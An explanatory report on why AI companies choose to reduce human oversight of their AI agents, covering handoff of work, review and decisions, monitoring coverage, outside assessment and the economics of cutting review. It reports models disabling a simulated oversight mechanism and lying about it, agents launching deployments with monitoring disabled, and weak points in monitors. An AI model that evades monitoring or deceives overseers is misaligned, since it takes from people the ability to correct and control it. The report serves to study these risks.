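# Why People Choose to Build AI Systems That Reduce Human Oversight

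## What does it mean to give up oversight of AI by choice?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's practical ability to see and judge what an AI system does, and to correct or stop it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, could once oversee nearly every step of their own engineering because people did the work. Since 2025 they have moved much of that work to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code, with little human input. Staff see a shrinking part of what the agents do. The companies chose this arrangement, and some of the people who chose it warn publicly that AI could escape human control.

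Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an example. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company is "delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems themselves", and that this trend, if it goes far enough, might raise the risk of people losing control over AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also aims to automate its research further, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety research organisation Apollo Research. The report quotes OpenAI's warning that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

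The statistician I. J. Good expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to machines once a machine could design a better machine. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that the result might be utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he pictured human scientists taking "a back seat", and wrote that if America and Russia built the first two such machines, the pair would presumably decide to merge. His best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, sometimes dated 1966), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo pointed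 out that writers who quote this passage almost always leave out both the opening claim and the condition. Good wanted the machine soon, and he expected it to provide the instructions for controlling it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is less optimistic about rivalry, and presents a formal model of teams that can gain by skimping on safety.

### Oversight, alignment and loss of control

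Current rules describe oversight in two different ways, both of which appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, requires that people be able to disregard and override what the system produces. Singapore's governance framework calls for checkpoints at which a person has to approve before the system continues. Its four triggers for these checkpoints are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits that the user has set. An organisation can satisfy the wording of either rule and still have little oversight in practice if the person with the power to override cannot tell when to use it.

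Oversight matters so much because AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they do not reliably pursue what their developers intend. Misalignment need not involve anything sinister. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with more than 100 expert contributors, describes an agent that learned to collect a coin in a game. The coin sat in the same place throughout training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Nobody could have told from the training runs alone whether the agent had learned to get the coin or to go to that place. The same difficulty persists with far more capable models. Developers cannot yet guarantee alignment, according to Pistillo and colleagues, and standard tests have recently failed to tell ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.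 If developers could verify that their agents were aligned, they could safely watch them less, but for now watching them is a large part of what protects developers.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Authors disagree about how severe a case must be for the term to apply. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Pistillo and colleagues also count temporary cases, and they use "bounded" loss of control for events that do great damage but that people can still contain. The international report also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine the people in charge, from passive loss of control. In the passive case, no system is hostile, but people come to rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that their own control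 weakens.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader account. It defines control as the ability to set goals that one could plausibly attain, and then reliably attain them. This requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which closely matches the seeing, judging and stopping in the definition of oversight. On this account, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because the loop can break. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level, so a manager may have firm control over this month's output while the company has lost control of something larger. The paper acknowledges that loss-of-control scenarios in this broad sense have existed for a long time, which makes the term less useful for marking an emergency. But the definition fits slow and willing change better than the takeover stories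 do.

Finally, recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own more capable successors. Much of the worry about control is about this prospect, since each generation of systems would shape the next. But Pistillo and colleagues argue that delegation is dangerous even before this happens, because a misaligned agent involved in training or testing could already pass on its flaws or hide them.

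### The infrastructure that agents run on

People usually choose to rely on AI agents by building infrastructure for them. This includes platforms that run thousands of agents, automated reviewers and monitors that read their output, training pipelines that turn their work into new models, and computing power that agents can use without approval. It also includes standing permissions, which let an agent take a whole class of actions from then on. Someone who grants a standing permission, instead of approving a single command, approves every later action of that kind in advance, including those nobody foresaw.

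How much it matters to give up oversight of an AI agent depends on what the agent can access. Pistillo and colleagues compare an agent whose job is to make code run faster on AI chips with the "automated AI researcher" that frontier developers hope to build. If misaligned, the first could do limited harm, while the second could influence both how a successor model learns and how the company tests it. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to track computing power above all other resources, because it limits the number and size of the experiments an agent can run.

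Bengio and colleagues say active loss of control would require three things: systems capable of undermining control, a tendency in those systems to do so, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. Nobody fully understands how to govern the second. Voluntary choice has most of its effect on the third, which depends almost entirely on what people decide to connect, permit and pay for.

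Not all of this infrastructure reduces oversight. Anthropic has an automated reviewer that reads proposed changes to its code before they are merged. When Anthropic tested it on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. A monitor like this can increase how much gets checked while reducing how much people see for themselves. Whether that trade is good depends on how often the monitor fails and whether it fails on the same things as the agents it checks.

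### The three parts of handoff

Handoff is the transfer of work, review or decisions from people to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues use the word specifically for AI research and development. They separate the three parts because people can give them up at different times and with different effects. In an invented example, five engineers maintain a hotel chain's booking system, and in January they give an AI agent a list of bugs to fix.

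At first the agent proposes each command and waits for an engineer to read and approve it, perhaps two hundred times a day. Oversight is nearly complete but very tedious. By March nobody has refused a request to open a file or run a test in weeks, so the team grants standing permission for both. In April it adds permission to edit code. The team has now handed off the work, but engineers still read every change before it reaches the live system, and they send some back.

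The agent and its copies soon finish sixty changes a day. The five people on the team cannot read that many carefully and do anything else, so their reading is now the bottleneck. In June they therefore set up a second AI system to read the changes first. It passes most of them and flags about four a day for a person, which means the team has handed off most of the review. An engineer who wants to know whether the other fifty-six were sound has to trust the second system or check them, and there is always more urgent work to do.

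Decisions come last, and Pistillo and colleagues divide them into direction-setting, which is choosing what to work on, and authorization, which is approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse effects if they were wrong. In August, the hotel team hands over direction-setting by letting the agents pick their own tasks from customer complaints. In October, it hands over most authorization by letting them release any change that the reviewing system has passed, except in the payments code, an exception the team may or may not keep. By December, the engineers learn what happened from a one-page, agent-written summary on Friday afternoons.

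The team could still shut the whole arrangement down in a minute. But to know that it should, somebody would have to notice a problem that the reviewing system had not flagged and the summary had left out, in code that none of the five has read since the summer. When the team stopped looking at the code, it also lost the ability to judge it, and kept only the formal power to stop the system. At no meeting that year did the team discuss giving up oversight. Each step dealt with a real nuisance, and the booking system may even run better than it did in January.

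At a frontier developer, the code may help train the next generation of agents, so every step matters more. Pistillo and colleagues count a handoff there as complete only when agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make decisions with no person involved. Progress in AI supplies the capability, but people have to grant the authority.

### When a handoff counts as voluntary

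People give up oversight of AI by choice when they have a workable alternative and know, at least roughly, what they are giving up. Oversight can also be lost in other ways, which call for different remedies.

An AI system might deceive its overseers by systematically giving them false beliefs in pursuit of some goal. Bengio and colleagues report laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs"; some models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. If the hotel engineers had given the agent more permissions because it had hidden its failures from them, they would have consented because of a false belief, and it would be odd to call the result their choice.

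A team has not chosen to give up oversight if someone with power over it threatened it until it gave way. Commercial pressure can feel like this kind of coercion but is usually weaker. A company that would lose customers by keeping human review can still decide to keep it. The distinction is less clear for a junior engineer whose manager requires the use of agents. The engineer has little choice, so the decision to examine is the manager's.

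People can also give up oversight by accident. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, yet the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was shut down. They call such a gap a "temporary, unintentional Handoff". Nobody at OpenAI decided to leave the agent running for those hours, but people had earlier chosen to run agents that act much faster than staff can respond, so even this accident resulted partly from a voluntary choice.

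A few people may want less human control over AI. Bengio and colleagues mention malicious actors, people who believe that less human control would be good, and people who grow attached to AI systems and want to free them of restrictions, but are uncertain how common these motives are. People who want to keep control but give up oversight to gain something else are harder to explain.

Part of the explanation is that people can each choose freely and still produce a result none of them wants. Suppose two developers would both rather keep slow, careful human review than see both drop it, but each believes the other will take the lead if it alone keeps the review. Both then drop it without being forced or fooled, and end up with the outcome they liked less. Anthropic describes its own position similarly. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably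 did the same, and it argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in front. This is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, since it is easy to make a promise that depends on a verification system nobody has built. It is better evidence that the company sees a gap between what it does and what it would prefer everyone to do. The public may also bear the consequences of these choices without having had any part in them.

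Informed people choose to give up oversight of AI for three kinds of reasons. Some developers and states fear that a less careful competitor will get ahead if they hold back. Some companies have a financial motive, because human attention is slow and expensive and AI agents could help the same staff produce more. Other people hope that handing work to AI will improve safety, because they expect it to find flaws and solve alignment problems faster than human researchers could.

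## How much have AI companies already handed over?

Frontier developers have handed AI systems most of the work of building AI and most of the checking of that work, but people still make the largest decisions. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure different things, so it is hard to compare them and even harder to assess their rivals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the fullest set of figures, covering how much AI research AI does, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published it in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

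### Work

Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share was above 80% in May 2026, and in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure covers only code accepted into the shared codebase, not drafts that engineers threw away. It measures who wrote the code, not who decided what the code should do. An engineer might spend a morning explaining a problem to Claude, reject two attempts and accept the third. The accepted code would presumably still count as Claude's, even though the engineer did much of the thinking.

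Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. This indicates how much activity there is to oversee, but not how much each agent gets done. OpenAI instead reports that, as of November, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This ratio measures effort, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's researchers had become several times as productive. Agents can put a lot of effort into dead ends or into things that no person would have bothered with.

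Pistillo and colleagues expect any ratio of AI activity to human activity to be inflated from now on, because agents are fast and companies use them heavily. They cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The researchers roughly estimate that one person reading full time would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read it all.

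Counting lines of code overstates productivity for similar reasons. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain because it measures quantity, not quality. Agents also write code that would not have been worth a person's time. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but probably nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting them as four years of saved labour would be wrong.

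Staff estimates are lower than the code count. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. There is good reason to be careful with such surveys. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different staff survey that Anthropic had used in a February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, among other things, and its earlier research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

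Even if the fourfold estimate were right, AI progress would not be four times as fast, because research also depends on computing power for experiments. The size of the speedup is disputed. Anthropic had estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the observed productivity gain to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a far lower requirement, guessing that progress would double if staff could work about five times as fast. If that guess is right, a true fourfold gain would be most of the gain needed to double progress.

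The clearest evidence of what AI agents can do without help comes from tasks with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The best model's average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A company can hand over a job like this without losing much oversight, because anyone can time the code and see whether it passes the checks, but much of AI research has no such test.

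### Review

Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, a transcript being the record of an agent's session. People read about 50 of these, after software has filtered the flags and AI has summarised them. Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but it does say that the monitors flag one or two in every thousand, and Pistillo and colleagues use this to work out the total:

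- At two flags per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week.
- At one flag per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week.

The 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic are one in a million (0.0001%) if the total is 50 million, or one in two million (0.00005%) if it is 100 million. They are one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. OpenAI's reporting implies that its system escalates a larger share for review, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding sessions. However, a session that the system escalates at OpenAI may not be equivalent to one that a person reads at Anthropic.

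These numbers are less damning than they look, because they cover only dedicated safety review and leave out the engineers who read their own agents' code before accepting it. Anthropic's figures also cover only its most-used internal platform. More importantly, the share that people read is a poor measure of oversight, which also depends heavily on how the company chooses what they read.

Suppose that 100 of the 50 million transcripts in some week contained serious sabotage. If people read 50 transcripts at random, they would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing even one of the bad ones. If they read 1% at random, or half a million transcripts, they would find about one. But if the monitors were very good at ranking transcripts by how worrying they are, all 50 transcripts people read could be real cases of sabotage, and the staff would know that something was badly wrong. A company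 that reads a tiny share with good monitors therefore has better oversight than one that reads ten thousand times as much at random.

It is much less clear how well the monitors work. They may have the same blind spots as the agents they check. Pistillo and colleagues also report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges "simple ways to disable monitoring". Apollo Research has tested automated reviewers at both companies by planting failures of varying severity in real agent transcripts and measuring what the reviewers missed. Nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers who follow them. Anthropic wrote that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the stages at which AI summarises the flags and people read them, and OpenAI has yet to set standards for how reliable its own reviewers should be. So the public cannot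 tell whether those 50 transcripts a week are the ones people most need to see.

Human reviewers also have very little spare capacity. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags needing a person's attention. At 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. In a real emergency, a company would presumably assign more staff, but it might also let AI systems settle more of the flags themselves, as they already do with nearly all of the 100,000 in an ordinary week.

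### Decisions

In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The term comes from a scale of automation that independent researchers proposed and Anthropic adopted, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At level 4, "AI leads", a person makes a high-level request and agents complete most of the task from start to finish, while people supervise, correct course and approve the result. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and Anthropic reports that Claude has not reached level 5 in any part of the work it measured, so roughly two thirds must be at level 3.

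By definition, a person still approves the output of work that AI leads, so the 26% is not a share of decisions. But people do seem to have given up many of the smaller decisions along the way, such as which approach to try first and when to abandon it. The executive summary of the Apollo report treats the 26% as a sign that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. According to the body of the report, which is more cautious and better supported, decision-making is the least advanced part of handoff, and senior staff such as chief executives and chief scientists still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Anthropic is considering a rule that would require human approval for certain decisions, but it hasn't said which ones.

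The average of about 26% also doesn't show how the automation is spread across projects, and Anthropic has published only the total. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks in every project, with a person closely involved in most steps of each one. Or it might lead every task in a quarter of the projects, in which case some lines of research already run from beginning to end with people only supervising and approving. The second case would be much closer to AI systems improving AI systems by themselves.

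Whether companies go on to hand over larger decisions depends partly on whether AI has good research judgement, which Anthropic has tried to measure. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment where the researcher took a detour that set the work back, 129 moments in all. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

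These percentages do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so Claude's suggestions were compared with some of the worst decisions in the sample, and Anthropic says the comparison is not like for like. Settling the question would require a control set of moments when the researcher chose well. Without one, a model that always recommended changing course could score well here even if it did badly everywhere else. The judge was also a Claude model, so it might rate suggestions like its own more highly.

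The comparison between models is more informative, because they all faced the same moments. With so few cases, chance could explain several points of the rise from 51% to 64% (about 66 wins to about 83), but probably not all of it. Picking the next step in an investigation is also a much smaller decision than choosing what to investigate. In a separate Anthropic project on AI supervision, agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

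### What an outside evaluator found

All the figures so far come from the companies themselves, and most measure activity. The most extensive outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines whether AI is making Anthropic's models improve faster. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

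The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

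METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, each calendar year now brings an extra year's worth of progress at the old rate, and AI accounts for about 0.8 of that extra year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident in ruling out one rival explanation, faster growth in training compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

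AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. This claim is broader than METR's finding, which applies to tasks with clear answers. Agents do best on such tasks, and progress on messier work may have sped up less. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and AI working alone cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. This fits Anthropic's own figures, in which most of the work is at the "collaborates" level.

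Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. The concern is reasonable, but readers must take METR's word for the strongest part of its case. The redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would have helped show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Pistillo and colleagues report that METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but that this check was dropped partway through the assessment.

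In at least one case, the private evidence was more worrying than the public version. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to "dramatic" acceleration, so even the tiny difference between 1.97 and 2 matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

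Anthropic says it plans to bring in embedded evaluators from several organisations. These outside assessors would have employee-like access and could see the same kind of data as its internal risk teams. OpenAI has published some of its own numbers but nothing comparable to METR's assessment, and even less information is available about other frontier developers.

### What the companies plan to hand over next

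OpenAI said in a September 2026 post, *Research Acceleration: The View Inside OpenAI*, that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that he saw a more than 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic as a company is less definite, writing that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

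Pistillo and colleagues cite Clark and OpenAI to conclude that frontier developers expect handoff to be complete between 2027 and 2028. This seems too strong, because Clark gave a personal forecast and OpenAI set a goal, and both concern what AI will be able to do. A company could have an AI system that can train its successor and still require a person to approve the training run. Handoff is complete only if people also give up that authority, and neither statement commits anyone to doing so.

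AI companies' plans imply that people will see much less of the work. Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, published in the online magazine *The Argument*, that this loss of oversight is part of what the companies intend. OpenAI and Anthropic want AI to do as much of their research as possible, and they want to run far more agents than people could watch. People would therefore have to learn what was happening from AI-written reports about research they might not understand, and new reports would arrive before anyone had finished the old ones. Piper notes that the companies describe most of this openly, and that the share of OpenAI's research computing power used to run internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months.

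Piper's evidence does not fully support her title. The companies do not seem to want less oversight for its own sake, and would presumably welcome fast automated research that people could also follow. They could reply that good monitors can replace a lot of human reading, which is true in principle, but outsiders have barely been able to test those monitors. And since OpenAI itself has warned about research that people no longer understand, the companies know that losing oversight is a likely result of their plan, and they are going ahead. Anthropic also says it would expect its automation figures to shift if developers agreed on a slower pace, so it evidently does not regard the current speed of handoff as fixed.

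## Why does human review come to look like a cost?

A company would have a reason to cut human review of its AI agents even if it had no competitors. Once agents do most of a job quickly, the people who check them take up most of the time that the job still needs. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made a similar argument in 1967 about machines with several processors, which speed up only the part of a calculation that the processors can share. In its general form, Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when one part of a process gets faster and the rest does not:

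speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time it used to take people, and s is AI's speed on that work relative to theirs. People do the rest, 1 − p, at their old speed. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI does its share 20 times as fast as people did.

| Share automated (p) | Days of human work | Days of AI work | Total days | Speed-up |
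| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.5 | 14.5 | 6.9 times |
| 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | 9.75 | 10.3 times |
| 1.00 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 times |

Automating the first 90% of the project makes it 6.9 times as fast. Automating the next 5% raises that to 10.3 times, and automating the last 5% raises it to 20. At 90%, people account for 10 of the 14.5 days the project now takes, or about 69%, although their part was a tenth of the original project. They work as fast as before, but a manager who wants the project finished much sooner can now do little except give them less to do.

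Pistillo and colleagues conclude that each step of automation speeds up work more than the last, so a company gives up more and more by holding back. This is true of speed but not of time saved, since each of the last two steps in the example saves 4.75 days. A company with a single project gains no more from the final step than from the one before it. A company that always has another project waiting could finish about 25 a year at 90% automation, 37 at 95%, and 73 with no people involved. AI developers rarely run out of projects. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

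Real projects would usually gain less than the formula suggests. AI may be much worse at the last 5% of the work than at the first 90%, because the difficult judgements are often in that last 5%. Other slow steps can also limit the gain. If 20 of the original 100 days went on experiments that AI could not speed up, removing the last five days of human work would raise the speed-up only from 3.5 times to 4.2 times.

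In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (2026), Juraj Blahunka describes running AI agents overnight with no people in the process. One agent managed others as they built 11 features for a phone app, and two AI reviewers checked each feature. Even without people, the model was working for only 26% of the 14.6-hour run. The rest went to tests, builds, other tool use and idle time. After a few changes to the set-up, the next run produced twice as many features.

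Anthropic as a whole also seems to be well short of the point where automating a little more work would speed it up a lot. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In Amdahl's formula, a doubling means that AI has taken over about half of what used to limit progress, if AI does that half instantly. Claude writes over 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, but writing code was never 90% of the work. So removing people from everything would not make Anthropic 20 times as fast. The incentive to remove people is much stronger for a single team if agents already do almost all of its work.

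### Where people have become the slow step

Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as people's, people will stop writing code and only review it. The company has already found that human code review became a new bottleneck as agents pushed more code through the organisation.

The most detailed measurements come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Among research staff, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to Park's Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). Claude sessions spent about 80% of their elapsed time waiting for human input.

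If all of that waiting disappeared and nothing else changed, each session would finish in a fifth of the time, but Anthropic would not get five times as much done. Anthropic pays no wages for an idle agent, and a person who runs five sessions at once, each active a fifth of the time, already gets about as much done as with one agent that never stops. Some of the waiting is also unrelated to review, because an agent waits while its user thinks of the next task or eats lunch. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

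Reading time is a better measure of how much work thorough review would take. Wilmers and colleagues calculated how long an employee would need to read a week of output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. Hochstein reports the results as 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. To have people read all the engineering and research output, Anthropic would need more than ten full-time readers for each engineer or researcher. Much of that output is probably not worth reading, but even a tenth of it would take a full working week to read.

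Staff time is also unusually valuable at a company like this. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, it earns about $68 billion a year. It has a little over 3,500 employees, so this is roughly $19 million a year per employee, or nearly $10,000 per hour worked. An hour an engineer spends reading transcripts wouldn't reduce revenue by $10,000, but with averages this high, managers will look hard at any routine that takes up a lot of people's time.

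The employees themselves find it hard to keep up. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) takes its title from one of them and quotes another on the "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. An engineer complained that agents ask for help with trivial and serious problems in the same tone, like children when one wants a juice box opened and another has cut a finger. People who cannot tell which requests are serious will spend much of their attention on trivial ones.

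Many employees have responded by automating part of the supervision. For example, they have built an agent that sorts other agents' requests, and they have one agent review another's work. The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to planning, monitoring and reviewing agents rose from 10% to 22%. As with Anthropic's automated code reviewer, more work gets checked, but people see less of it themselves.

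A company can keep some human review without slowing anything down by having people read a sample of changes after release. The reviewers can then only repair damage, so this works well for a misplaced button but badly for anything irreversible.

### Why checks seem less worthwhile as agents improve

Review seems to become less useful as its cost grows, because better agents make fewer mistakes for people to find. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often for a year. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier, although another copy of Claude judged the results.

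Wilmers and colleagues also compared code written by agents with code that the same people had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. They found no difference in how often staff later deleted or reverted it, according to Park. But the comparison covers only code that had got into the codebase, and engineers presumably read a lot of it first, so it cannot show how good the agents' code would have been without that review.

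A sensible calculation can lead the invented hotel chain to review less. Suppose an engineer's time to read one change costs the chain $100, and a faulty change costs $2,000 if nobody catches it. When one change in ten is faulty, careful reading saves an average of $200 per change, twice what it costs. The agents then improve until only one change in fifty is faulty. Reading a change now saves $40 on average but still costs $100, so a manager who looks at the accounts will want to stop the reviews.

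Now suppose that one change in a million also exposes every guest's card details, at a cost of $200 million. If the readers would notice the problem, this adds $200 to the average value of reading a change, so the chain should keep them. But at sixty changes a day, the chain would expect one such change about every 46 years. Its records would almost certainly contain no example, and the manager would see only an expensive team that rarely finds anything.

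### Who gains and who pays

The hotel chain would at least bear the losses from its own mistake. AI developers may not, because some of the harm they could cause would fall on other people. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to someone other than the person making the choice.

In another invented example, an AI company can save $200 million a year by dropping a check, but doing so adds a 0.1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of harm. The company can lose at most $50 billion, because beyond that it is bankrupt and its owners owe nothing more.

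- The company's expected loss is 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million a year. It comes out $150 million ahead by dropping the check.
- Society's expected loss is 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. Even after counting the company's saving, society is $800 million worse off.

The company therefore drops a check that society would keep, even if nobody there is reckless or wrong about the odds. The company would keep the check only if dropping it added a risk of more than 0.4% a year, but for society the check is worth keeping at anything above 0.02%. When the added risk is between these two figures, a company that cares only about its own money will make the wrong choice for everyone else.

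The answer depends heavily on how much the company is worth. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion by June 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). If its owners stood to lose all of that in the accident, their expected loss would be $965 million a year and they would keep the check. So a very valuable company has a selfish reason to be careful that a small one lacks. This reason is weaker for harms many times larger than the company's value, which are the harms that people worried about loss of control have in mind. Investors also value the company so highly partly because they expect it to grow quickly, so caution that slowed its growth could lower its value.

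Externalities can favour automation too. If dropping the check also made AI cheaper or better, and customers gained $900 million a year beyond what they paid, society would be slightly better off. Nobody knows the true size of the benefits or the risks, so the example cannot show that AI companies automate too much, only that their profits are a poor guide to whether they do.

Anthropic's October 2026 application to sell shares to the public illustrates the gap. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing has little about the risks to anyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. It is hard to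 blame Anthropic for the imbalance, since such a filing is meant to tell investors how they might lose money. For the same reason, the company lists extra safety testing as something that could hurt its competitive position. An investor reading the filing could reasonably treat both an accident and the effort to prevent one as threats to the share price.

### Spending that makes it harder to slow down

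In an amendment to the filing on 2 November, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, EconoTimes reports. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic would need about 13 years to take in $895 billion. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the commitments depends on contractual conditions or can be terminated, and that some payments run to 2045. The remaining $682 billion equals about ten years of revenue at the current rate.

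Companies that rent computing power to AI developers earn more when customers run more agents, so they have little reason to want human attention to limit how many a customer can run.

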